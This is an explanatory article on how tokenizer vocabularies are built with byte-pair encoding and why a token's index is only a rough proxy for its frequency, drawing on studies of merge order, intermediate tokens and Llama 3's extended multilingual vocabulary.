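# How tokenizer vocabulary design affects language model behaviour on simple tasks

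## What a tokenizer does and how byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units from a fixed list called its vocabulary, and it handles some better than others. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that models that repeat random sequences of common English words with 98.6 to 99.9% accuracy make more mistakes on arbitrary tokens, and that their accuracy tends to fall as the tokens come from later in the vocabulary.

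A tokenizer is a program, separate from the model, that cuts text into tokens and turns tokens back into text. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, a single character or a fraction of a character. Developers normally build the tokenizer from its own sample of text and fix its vocabulary before they train the model on tokenized text.

Most current models build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to read or produce any others. This was a serious problem for languages like German, where speakers freely form new compounds. Using single characters would cover every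 word, but it makes the text very long, and the computation a model needs grows with length. BPE is a compromise that keeps frequent words as single tokens and splits rare words into several smaller pieces.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary, a function that maps a string of characters to a string of tokens, and a function that maps tokens back to characters by joining them end to end. Splitting a text into tokens and joining them again must return exactly the original text.

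### From text to scores and back

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) splits the string "tiktoken is great!" into tokens using o200k_base, GPT-4o's vocabulary. (The documentation of a third-party library, *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, lists the same vocabulary for the GPT-5 series.) The computer stores the string as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, using UTF-8, a standard that encodes each character as one to four bytes. Plain English letters, spaces and punctuation take one byte each, so this string has 18 characters and 18 bytes. The tokenizer groups the bytes into six tokens, two of which begin with a space: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!".

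Each token has a number called its token index. Here the indices are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The tokenizer passes only these six integers to the model.

Inside the model, each index selects one row of a table. This row is the token's embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers adjusted during training, and the model receives the token only in this form. The model's layers then combine the embeddings of all the tokens so far into a new vector, h, at the last position. To predict the next token, the model uses a second set of vectors, the unembeddings, with one for each token in the vocabulary. If uⱼ is the unembedding of token j, that token's score is the dot product sⱼ = uⱼ · h, and its probability is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sₖ) over every token k in the vocabulary. Some models use the same table for embeddings and unembeddings.

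A selection rule then picks one token, such as the most probable, and adds its index to the sequence. This repeats until generation ends. The tokenizer then looks up the bytes for each index, joins them and decodes the result as UTF-8.

Vocabulary size affects the model's architecture only at these two ends, but it can account for a large share of the model's parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its smallest version represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so one table holds about 38.6 million numbers, a third of the 117 million parameters that OpenAI gave for that model.

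A token's index is only a row number, so tokens 2488 and 2489 are no more alike to the model than any other two. This means that in the copying puzzle, a high index cannot itself make a token hard to copy, and the cause must be something that tends to go with a high index. Copying also depends on both of the token's vectors. The model uses the embedding to recognize the token when it first appears and the unembedding to give it the highest score later, so one poor vector is enough to make the copy fail.

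Another vocabulary can also split the same string differently. GPT-4's older vocabulary, cl100k_base, splits "tiktoken" into "t", "ik" and "token". Developers sometimes change tokenizers between versions of a model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the updated tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the kind of content.

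### Pre-tokenization, bytes and special tokens

Before merging starts, most tokenizers split the text into chunks, a step called pre-tokenization, and no token can span two chunks. The split can be as simple as dividing at spaces, which keeps a common phrase like "it is" from becoming a single token. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports that unrestricted BPE filled vocabulary slots with many versions of the same word, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". GPT-2's tokenizer therefore keeps letters, digits and punctuation in separate tokens, but it lets a space join the word after it because this considerably reduces the number of tokens.

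That exception explains the " is" and " great" above. It also means a word has one token at the very start of a text and another in the middle of a sentence. In GPT-4's vocabulary, "world" is token 14957 and " world" is token 1917 (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). The model has to learn from examples that the two mean much the same.

Pre-tokenization rules are handwritten patterns, and they can treat similar text inconsistently. GPT-2's pattern recognises the straight apostrophe in "how's" but not the curly one that word processors insert, and it splits "HOW'S" differently from "how's". GPT-4's pattern treats uppercase and lowercase contractions the same way. It also splits long numbers into groups of at most three digits.

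Despite its name, byte-pair encoding (BPE) started from characters in its early implementations for language, and built larger tokens by merging them. A model meant to handle any text would then need a starting vocabulary that covers all of Unicode, the international standard for characters. Radford and colleagues put that at over 130,000 symbols, when whole BPE vocabularies usually had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Starting from bytes takes only 256 symbols, which can represent every possible string. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 merges characters and uses bytes only for those too rare to have their own token.

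Byte-level vocabularies work less well for scripts other than Latin. The Japanese for "happy birthday", お誕生日おめでとう, has nine characters and 27 bytes. In OpenAI's comparison, it takes 14 tokens with GPT-3's vocabulary and eight with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's vocabulary still splits the character 誕 into two tokens, neither of which is a complete character, and joins the next two characters, 生日, into one token. The Japanese word for birthday is 誕生日, but 生日 alone is the Chinese word, so the merge probably came from Chinese text.

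Encoding text with a byte-level tokenizer and then decoding it always returns the original text, but a model can generate a sequence of tokens whose bytes are not valid UTF-8. Software usually shows the invalid bytes as the replacement character �.

Finally, a vocabulary contains special tokens, which do not come from merging. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one marker that developers put between documents in the training text. Chat models also have markers for the start and end of each message. The tokenizer looks for special tokens separately and replaces each one directly with its index. Developers can add more to a finished model, but each one needs a new row in the embedding table and a new unembedding. These typically start as small random numbers and carry no information until further training.

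### Building the vocabulary

BPE training takes a sample of text and a target size, and proceeds as follows.

1. Split the text into words by the pre-tokenization rules and count how often each word occurs.
2. Write every word as a sequence of the smallest symbols, bytes or characters. These symbols are the starting vocabulary.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring symbols inside the words, with each word weighted by its frequency.
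4. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. Give the token the next free index, and add the rule to the end of a list of merges.
5. Go back to step 3, and stop when the vocabulary has reached its target size.

The final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. In Sennrich and colleagues' version, the number of merges is the only setting to choose.

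Their paper includes a toy corpus small enough to work through by hand: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The ten different letters take indices 0 to 9. In the first count, "e" followed by "s" and "s" followed by "t" each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". If ties go to the pair that comes first, "e" and "s" merge. The table shows the first four merges.

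| Merge | Count | Index of new token | low (5) | lower (2) | newest (6) | widest (3) | Tokens in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t | 79 |
| e + s | 9 | 10 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t | 70 |
| es + t | 9 | 11 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est | 61 |
| l + o | 7 | 12 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est | 54 |
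| lo + w | 7 | 13 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est | 47 |

The original version differs only in adding a marker to the end of each word, so its third merge would join "est" to the marker.

Each merge depends on how often a pair of tokens occurs after all the earlier merges, which can differ from how often the letters occur together in the text. In the example, the pair "w" and "e" occurs eight times at the start, more often than "l" and "o". But six of those eight are in "newest", where the first merge combines the "e" with the "s" to form the token "es". This leaves only two occurrences of "w" and "e", so "l" and "o" merge before them.

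The second merge also leaves behind a token, "es", that no longer occurs in the corpus because all nine of its occurrences have become part of "est". This intermediate token, formed on the way to a longer one, keeps its place in the vocabulary and its index, 10. Sennrich and colleagues found the same thing in real data. Their tokenizer's vocabulary included "safeguar", though every occurrence of it had been merged into "safeguard".

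### Cutting up a new word

To tokenize new text, the program again splits it into words and the words into symbols. It then merges the neighbouring pair that comes earliest in the list of merges, and repeats this, without counting anything, until no listed pair is left.

The word "lowest" is not in the toy corpus. It starts as l, o, w, e, s, t. The first rule gives l, o, w, es, t; the second gives l, o, w, est; the third gives lo, w, est; and the fourth gives low, est. The two resulting tokens are both sensible parts of the word. None of the four rules applies to "newer", so it stays as five separate letters, even though "newest" is the most common word in the corpus. The toy vocabulary has no "c", so a tokenizer that starts from characters would have to replace the "c" in "clown" with a token for unknown symbols, while a byte-level tokenizer would not.

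The order of the merge rules can change how a word is split. A fifth merge in the toy corpus would join "n" and "e", which occur together six times. The word "nest" could then begin with "ne", but the rule joining "e" and "s" comes earlier and is applied first, so the word is split into "n" and "est".

The program follows this order rather than searching for the shortest result, so a bigger vocabulary does not guarantee fewer tokens for a given word. GPT-3's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five tokens and keeps "establishment" whole. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a vocabulary about four times as large but produces six tokens, splitting "establishment" into "est" and "ablishment". Tokens are longer on ordinary text than in the toy corpus; OpenAI gives an average of about four bytes per token in the description of its tokenizer library.

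Some tokenizers don't order their vocabularies this way. WordPiece also merges one pair at a time, but Lesci and colleagues show that it divides each pair's count by the counts of its two parts, so an early WordPiece token may not be frequent. Unigram starts from a large set of candidate tokens and removes the least useful, so it has no merge order.

### Tokenizer text, model text and test text

Writers often call a token frequent or rare without saying in which text, which causes confusion because three texts are involved. The tokenizer's training text determines the merges, and therefore which tokens exist and the order in which they are added to the vocabulary. The model's training text determines how many examples of each token the model gets, and so how well it can learn the token's vectors. The test text is what an experimenter gives the finished model.

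A tokenizer and its model are often trained on different texts, sometimes on purpose. Karpathy and Turgutlu describe a developer who puts extra Japanese into the tokenizer's sample. More merges then go to Japanese, so Japanese text takes fewer tokens and more of it fits within the number of tokens a model can process at once. The developer could still train the model on little Japanese. In the toy case, someone could build the vocabulary above and then train a model on text that never contains "low", even inside a longer word. Token 13 would still have an embedding and an unembedding, but the model would have no examples from which to learn how to use them.

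Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Mixture Inference* that the text used to train a tokenizer should ideally be representative of the text used to train the model. They warn that a mismatch can lead to inefficient tokenization and to "glitch tokens" that trigger strange behaviour in the model.

The copying experiment involves all three texts. Its test text consists of random tokens, a kind of text that neither the tokenizer nor the model had in training, so that the model cannot succeed by recalling a passage. To find out whether rarer tokens are harder to copy, Niu and colleagues would ideally have used each token's frequency in the model's training text, but they did not have it. Meta has not disclosed the training data of its Llama models, and even where the data are public, counting tokens in so much text takes a lot of computation. They instead used the token index, which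 comes from the tokenizer's training text. They acknowledge the difference in a footnote but consider the index a reasonable estimate.

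## What a token's index tells and what it does not

The copying experiment uses a token's index to estimate how often the token appeared in the model's training data. In most BPE vocabularies, the index labels a row of the embedding table, sets the priority of a merge when the tokenizer splits text, and shows when the token's two parts became the most frequent pair in the tokenizer's training text. Only the last of these connects the index to frequency, and the connection is looser than it appears.

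### The index as a label

All of a trained model's tokens can be given new indices without any user noticing a difference. Suppose token i becomes token π(i). Row i of the embedding table moves to row π(i), the unembeddings move in the same way, and the tokenizer sends π(i) wherever it used to send i. For any text, the model then receives the same vectors as before, so its layers compute the same h. The score of the token that used to be number j is still uⱼ · h, and the sum in the probability formula has the same terms in a different order, so each token keeps its probability. The tokenizer then turns the new index back into the same piece of text.

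Renumbering the tokens before training makes no systematic difference either. Developers usually fill every row of both tables with random numbers drawn in the same way, so a token with a new index just starts with different random numbers.

Some developers renumber their tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages whose indices run from the most to the least frequent token in a corpus. Its developers call this order behaviourally neutral because it doesn't change the vocabulary, the merge rules or how any input is tokenized. They chose it because some training software benefits when tokens of similar frequency are side by side. One example is adaptive softmax, an output layer that reduces computation by dividing the vocabulary into frequency bands. The index matters in a model with such a layer because it determines which band a token falls into. The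 Llama models have an ordinary output layer that treats all tokens alike.

When a token's index is also its merge priority, renumbering the vocabulary changes how the tokenizer splits text unless the old order is kept somewhere. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's tokenizer library stores the token each merge produced but not the two parts it joined. The library therefore has to rely on the order of the tokens to determine the merges.

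### The index as a merge priority

The tokenizer applies the earliest merges first, so reordering them can change how it splits a word. If the rule joining "n" and "e" moved to the top of the toy list, "nest" would become "ne", "s" and "t" instead of "n" and "est".

Hayase and colleagues warn that carelessly reordering merges produces unfamiliar splits and can leave some tokens that no text will ever produce. The only safe change they find is reordering a stretch of consecutive merges in which each token appears only as the left part or only as the right part.

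A published merge list can leak information about the tokenizer's training text, so in *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) investigated whether a trained model still needs the list. They took Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 151,645 tokens, and changed only how its prompts were split into tokens. The model kept all its vectors and could still use the full vocabulary in its output.

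Two of Sawada and Goyal's methods ignore the merge list and are meant to keep the number of tokens low. Left-to-right cutting always takes the longest token that matches the start of the remaining text, and maximal compression uses the fewest tokens possible. For the other methods, they deliberately damaged the tokenization by shuffling the merge list, splitting everything into single characters, or deleting random merges and all the later merges that depended on them. In their example, the standard method cuts "quantize" into "qu", "an" and "tize", a shuffled list might give "qua", "nti" and "ze", and maximal compression gives "quant" and "ize".

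They tested the model on two sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC and MMLU), on translation into English, and on continuing 5,899 openings of scientific papers. The translation scores in the table come from COMET, which rates how well a translation preserves meaning, and the continuation scores come from MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text. Higher scores are better for both. The last column gives the average edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a prompt's new tokenization and its standard one.

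| Prompt tokenization | ARC | MMLU | German to English | Czech to English | Continuation | Distance from standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.502 | 0.685 | 0.904 | 0 |
| Left to right | 0.903 | 0.705 | 0.495 | 0.633 | 0.985 | 0.165 |
| Maximal compression | 0.863 | 0.678 | 0.494 | 0.633 | 0.927 | 0.139 |
| Shuffled merges | 0.853 | 0.617 | 0.478 | 0.633 | 0.245 | 0.959 |
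| Single characters | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.520 | 0.399 | 0.964 |
| 149,802 merges deleted | 0.860 | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.531 | 0.170 | 0.966 |

Even heavy damage lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions by only a few points, which Sawada and Goyal attribute to the short answers. Shuffling the merges lowered the score on continuations, where the model writes at length, from 0.904 to 0.245. The two compression methods did not harm the continuation score.

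In Czech, left-to-right cutting and shuffled merges have the same COMET score, but their BLEU scores differ widely. BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, is 18.4 for the standard method, 12.8 for left-to-right cutting and 3.5 for shuffled merges. Left-to-right cutting therefore did lower translation quality in Czech, and shuffling the merges lowered it far more.

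The last column suggests an explanation, since left-to-right cutting and maximal compression alter roughly one token in six or seven, while shuffling alters nearly all of them. The model seems to need text cut mostly as it was in training, and the merge list is only one way to do that. The five-point gain on MMLU from a tokenization the model never trained on is odd and needs replication, since it comes from a single model.

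When tokens were deleted at random, performance began to decline only after about 70,000 deletions, nearly half the vocabulary. Sawada and Goyal describe it as still quite stable at 107,060 and 115,604 deletions. They suggest that the model relies on a core of well-trained tokens, or that ordinary text rarely uses large parts of the vocabulary.

None of this can explain a drop in copying accuracy on random tokens, because the experimenter picks those tokens directly and there is no text for the merge rules to split.

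### The order as a trace of frequency

BPE merges the most frequent pair at each step, and the count of the chosen pair never rises from one merge to the next. A merge can lower but not raise the counts of other existing pairs, because it uses up some of their tokens. Any new pair contains the new token, so it cannot occur more often than that token does. In the toy corpus, the counts are 9, 9, 7 and 7. Apart from ties, merged tokens are therefore ordered from most to least frequent, as counted in the tokenizer's own training text at the moment of merging.

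Hayase and colleagues used this to work out what kinds of text went into a tokenizer. Suppose the training text mixed n kinds of text, such as English and Python code, in unknown shares α₁ to αₙ, and that someone has a sample of each kind, all of the same size. Apply the tokenizer's first t − 1 merges to every sample, and let c(i, p, t) be the number of times the pair p then occurs in sample i. The pair that the tokenizer merged at step t, mₜ, must have been the most frequent one in the mixture at that point. So for every other pair p,

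Σᵢ αᵢ c(i, mₜ, t) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ c(i, p, t).

An example with invented numbers shows how such inequalities narrow down the mixture. Suppose a share α of the text is English and the remaining 1 − α is code. "t" followed by "h" occurs 50 times in the English sample and 10 times in the code sample, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 0 times in the English and 40 times in the code. If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, then 50α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 40(1 − α), so English makes up at least 37.5% of the text. If it merged the semicolon and the line break next, ahead of "a" and "n", which occur together 30 times in the English and 5 times in the code, then 40(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 5(1 − α), so English makes up at most about 54%. A real merge list has thousands of such steps, each with many competing pairs. In GPT-4o's list, the merge of a semicolon and a line break comes 52nd, which suggests that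 the tokenizer's training text contained a lot of code.

Because the samples are not the actual training text, their counts are slightly off, and usually no mixture satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues therefore add an allowance vₜ for each merge and vₚ for each pair to the left side of the inequality, then look for the shares that need the smallest total allowance. This is a linear program, meaning that the constraints and the quantity to minimise are all linear. There are far too many constraints to write out, so the solver starts with a few, finds a solution, adds the constraints that this solution violates, and repeats until a solution violates none.

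To test the method, they trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on 10 GB of text mixed in known, random proportions. They compared the method with two simpler ones. One uses how compactly the tokenizer encodes each kind of text, and the other assigns each token in the vocabulary to the kind of text where it is most common. The table converts their results for mixtures of five kinds of text into typical errors, in percentage points.

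| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | English web, books, code, etc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge order | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Compactness of encoding | 9.8 | 5.4 | 14 |
| Sorting the vocabulary | 8.7 | 11 | 15 |
| Random guess | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The merge order gives very precise information about frequency, but only in the text the tokenizer learned from. In a further test with ten languages, Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in Wikipedia, while the tokenizers had learned from general web pages. The typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points, even though the languages were the same.

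The order also reflects the training text as a whole and reveals little about its individual sources. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tokenizer reveals if a given website was in its training text, using tokenizers trained on random halves of a set of 4,133 websites. Merge orders with and without the site were so alike that a test based on them did no better than chance. Looking for unusual tokens from the site worked much better, scoring 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

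*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains the difference with a simple model in which a string becomes a token if its frequency in the whole text passes a threshold. Common strings would pass it without any single site, but a rare string may pass only because one site repeats it many times. The model is an idealisation, since real merges depend on one another, but it shows why some of the last tokens in a vocabulary may be there because of one source. If the developers leave that source out of the language model's training text, those tokens will hardly ever appear in it.

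### Tokens that vanish into longer ones

A token's count when a merge creates it can differ greatly from its count in the finished tokenization. The difference is most extreme for intermediate tokens. In the toy corpus, "es" has the lowest index of all the merged tokens, but its final count is zero.

A token's index does not show whether people use that token by itself. In the Qwen vocabulary, token 115135 is the Chinese idiom 莫名其妙 ("baffling"). Token 115134 is 莫名其, the idiom's first three characters, which mean nothing on their own. Chinese writers use them only as part of the full idiom.

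Sun and colleagues measured how common intermediate tokens are in six current vocabularies. They tokenized C4, a large collection of English web pages, and calculated for each token the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is the number of times the token occurs in the final result and F₂ is the number of times it occurs inside longer tokens built from it. For "es" in the toy corpus, R is 0 / (0 + 9) = 0, and for "est" it is 9 / (9 + 0) = 1.

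A low ratio alone does not identify an intermediate token, because useful pieces such as "re" and whole words such as "import" also occur mostly inside longer tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore also measured how varied each token's neighbours are, computing entropy separately for the left and right sides. The token "includ" has only a few likely successors, among them "e", "ing" and "ed", while many different tokens can follow "re". They counted a token as intermediate only if both its ratio and the lower of its two entropies fell below set limits.

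| Vocabulary | Tokens examined | Low ratio only | Low ratio and low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 107,963 | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen | 94,376 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 128,856 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 13.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The figures cover only tokens made of basic Latin characters. They also depend on the limits, which Sun and colleagues set differently for the first three vocabularies and the last three, so comparing the two groups means little. For the first group, they give the limit on the ratio as 0.15 in the text but 0.25 in the table. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of 4 to 10%.

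They then removed the intermediate tokens from finished models without further training. Whenever one appeared in a text, their program split it into its parts and tried to join them differently. The original Qwen tokenizer splits " corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions", while the modified one splits it into " corruption" and "s".

The change made little difference to ordinary text. On sentences that each contained at least one intermediate token, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by about half a point or less. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the two values were 9.9 and 9.4. Texts took about 1.5% more tokens. Scores on a standard reading test fell from 0.833 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.806 to 0.804 for Llama-3.1-8B.

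Removing intermediate tokens helped with misspelled text, where they tend to appear. The word "assembly" is a single token, but the misspelling "asssembly" becomes "ass" and the rare token "sembly". When Sun and colleagues put errors of this kind into 10,000 questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 points with the modified one. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 0.98 and 0.29 points, respectively.

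Other researchers prevent the problem while building the vocabulary. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) can drop a token after merging it into a longer one if nearly all its occurrences were in the merged pair, as with "entucky" in "Kentucky". *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) uses such tokens to build longer ones but never passes them to the model.

### Other places where index and frequency part

The lowest indices in a byte-level vocabulary usually belong to the 256 single bytes, and their order has nothing to do with frequency. Thirteen of these bytes cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text. Developers also insert some tokens by hand. Hayase and colleagues found that the first 1,395 merges in the list for Google's Gemma, which BPE did not select, consist only of line breaks, tabs and spaces.

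Far down the list, many merges have the same count. The SentencePiece library breaks these ties by length, so from about halfway down, the merges in its tokenizers form groups that run from short to long. Within such a group, a higher index means a longer token with the same count.

Even if token indices perfectly recorded word frequencies in the tokenizer's training text, they would be a poor guide to the model's training text if the two differed. Meta reported that about 82% of the training data for its first Llama model came from two collections of web pages and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimate from the merge order that the tokenizer's text was only 11.3% English web pages and 23.1% books. They suspect that Meta used more books for the tokenizer because books have a more standard vocabulary. If so, a word that is common in novels but rare online would have a lower index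 than its frequency in the model's training text would justify.

### Measuring the relation directly

When a tokenizer's training text is public, researchers can compare index and frequency directly. Tong and colleagues did so for tokenizers they had built, counting tokens in the same text that had produced the merges. For tokens with an index i above 9,782, frequency was roughly proportional to 1/i^α for a constant α, which is a power law. Using the same text for both steps is the most favourable case. The fitted curve also shows only the general trend, not how far individual tokens fall from it.

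In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared the indices of GPT-2's tokens with their frequencies in OpenWebText, a public recreation, about nine billion tokens long, of GPT-2's unreleased training data. The rank correlation was −0.725, where −1 would mean that every higher index belongs to a rarer token and 0 would mean no relation. Squared, this means the order of the indices accounts for a little over half of the variation in the order of the frequencies.

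An individual token's index can be far from its frequency rank. GPT-2's token " practition" has index 17629, lower than " practitioners" at 24068 and " practitioner" at 32110. Yet a search of OpenWebText found " practition" in only 13 places, mostly misspellings and words broken across lines.

Some vocabulary entries go unused even in very large texts. Pythia, a family of open models, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 214 of Pythia's 50,277 vocabulary entries never occur in that data. The share is much larger in smaller samples. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) tested several conventional tokenizers on 5 GB of text and found that between 5 and 18% of their vocabularies never appeared.

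### When the index is a fair proxy

The index is a fair proxy for frequency when the vocabulary comes from a single run of BPE, its indices follow merge order, and the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar text. This does not apply to bytes, special tokens or tokens inserted by hand. For the remaining tokens, a higher index suggests that a token is rarer but does not show by how much.

The proxy works for averages over wide ranges of the vocabulary, but not for individual tokens. It is reasonable to compare the first 10,000 merged tokens with the last 10,000, since exceptions like " practition" make up a small part of each group. But a correlation of −0.725 over the whole vocabulary is compatible with almost any order within a narrow range, so comparisons between two tokens a few hundred places apart are unreliable.

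Intermediate tokens are rarer than their index suggests, which biases results in a known direction. If a model copies rare tokens badly, intermediate tokens with low indices will lower its average accuracy at the start of the vocabulary, so the decline with index will understate the effect of frequency. A decline could also be due to length rather than frequency, because later tokens tend to be longer. An experimenter who has the model's training text can avoid most of these problems by counting tokens directly, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did for Pythia.

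A vocabulary extended with a second run of merges fails the first condition. The second run starts with its own most frequent pairs, so its first token may be far more common than the last token of the original vocabulary, which comes just before it in the order.

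## How multilingual tokens are added to a vocabulary

Meta made Llama 3's vocabulary by adding about 28,000 tokens to a list that OpenAI had built mainly from code and English. Meta could instead have trained a new tokenizer on text in many languages. Developers who start from a finished model often append tokens to its existing vocabulary.

| Route | Order of indices | Merge priority | Vectors of the multilingual tokens |
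|---|---|---|---|
| Train one tokenizer on a multilingual mixture | A single sequence with all languages interleaved | Follows the index | Start at random and train along with all the others |
| Extend a vocabulary, then train the model | Old tokens first, then a block with its own order | Old merges come before new ones | Start at random and train along with all the others |
| Append tokens to a trained model | Old tokens first, then the new ones | Usually last, though some software matches the new tokens first | Start from values the developers choose and train only in a later, shorter run |

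### One tokenizer for many languages

OpenAI took the first route for GPT-4o, as did Mistral for its Nemo model. Hayase and colleagues estimate from the order of each tokenizer's merges that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not English, and 47% for Nemo's. They estimate only 3% for the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share.

In a joint run, pairs from all languages are ranked by a single count. The training mixture for GPT-4o's tokenizer is estimated to be about 28% English and 1.4% Hindi. A pair that is as common within Hindi as "t" and "h" are within English therefore has a twentieth of the count and is merged much later. Tokens from languages with less data tend to have high indices, but they don't start at any particular index.

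Sharing a vocabulary also means that texts take more tokens. In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 24,000-token tokenizer for each of 21 European languages, and joint tokenizers for all 21. The table shows how many tokens the same sentences take compared with the single-language tokenizer, so 2.00 means twice as many.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | French | Finnish | Bulgarian | Greek |
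|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 128,000 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Joint | 256,000 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

With a vocabulary of the same size, the joint tokenizer needs far fewer tokens than Llama 3's for Finnish, Bulgarian and Greek, but about 8% more for English. The comparison somewhat favours the joint tokenizer, because Llama 3's vocabulary also has to cover code and languages outside the 21.

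### The parts of Llama 3's vocabulary

Macijauskas (2024), in *Are Llama 3 and GPT-4 tokenizers the same?*, compared the published Llama 3 and GPT-4 vocabularies token by token. They first differ at index 100256, after 100,256 identical tokens. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives Llama 3's vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens. The published file has 128,256 entries, the last 256 of which are special tokens.

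| Indices | Number of tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 256 | Single bytes |
| 256 to 100255 | 100,000 | Merges from GPT-4's vocabulary |
| 100256 to 127999 | 27,744 | Merges added by Meta |
| 128000 to 128255 | 256 | Special tokens |

Meta extended the vocabulary before training, so the added tokens had vectors from the first step, like every other token.

Meta found that the vocabulary extension had no effect on English tokenization, mostly because the tokenizer applies the old merges first. A new merge can only join pieces that the old merges left apart, so no word takes more tokens than before.

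The added block begins with very common pairs, as expected from a second run of BPE. Token 100256 is a space followed by the first byte of many Arabic letters. Token 100257 is the Arabic letter alef followed by that byte, which is how the Arabic word for "the" begins. Token 100258 is a Thai vowel with two of the three bytes of another Thai character. These pairs were too rare in OpenAI's text to be among the 100,000 merges, but they were the most frequent pairs left in Meta's.

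Tokens 100259 and 100260 are "џ" and "џџ". The letter belongs to the Serbian alphabet, but it does not appear twice in a row in Serbian words. Long runs of it appear when a program reads binary data as Cyrillic text, so Meta's sample probably included some corrupted files. If Meta removed such files from the model's training data, these two tokens are much rarer there than their position at the start of the block suggests.

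The number of merges in the published files is a poor guide to the size of the vocabulary. In the forum thread *Why there are way more merges then vocabulary tokens in llama-3 model*, a user asked why this was true of the Llama 3 file from Hugging Face, a company whose software libraries are standard for open models. Hayase and colleagues attribute the extra merges to the program that converted the file. The program lists every pair of tokens that together spell another token, so " the" has three merges, but the tokenizer only ever uses one of them.

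### Three different mixtures of text

Meta describes the added block as 28,000 tokens "from select non-English languages". Hayase and colleagues estimated that only about half of the text behind the added merges was non-English. The table compares their estimates for both sets of merges with the model's own training data, as Meta reports it.

| Kind of text | GPT-4's merges (estimate) | Added merges (estimate) | Llama 3's training data |
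|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English | 3% | 48% | 8% |
| Code | 63% | 30% | 17% |
| Everything else, mostly English | 34% | 21% | 75% |

The label "28,000 non-English tokens" is therefore a simplification. It may still be more accurate than the 48% suggests, because the estimates are shares of text, not of tokens. GPT-4's merges already covered the common pairs in English and code, so more of the new merges went to other languages. Hardly any of the first fifty added merges look like English or code.

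The estimate is also less certain than those for ordinary tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues checked their method on tokenizers built in a single run, not on extended ones, and nobody outside Meta knows the true mixture.

Some of its details do fit other evidence. The non-English languages with the largest estimated shares are Japanese (4.1%), Russian (3.4%) and Turkish (3.2%), while Telugu and Sinhala both have 0.0%. Signe and colleagues found that Llama 3's tokenizer needs 7.4 times as many tokens for Telugu as a tokenizer trained on Telugu alone, and 6.7 times as many for Sinhala.

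Non-English text made up 48% of the text used to create the added merges but 8% of the model's training data. This gap matters more for the copying experiment, in which accuracy drops sharply where the added block begins. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first counts bytes and the second counts tokens, and Meta raised the non-English share during training without giving figures. But the difference in units is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

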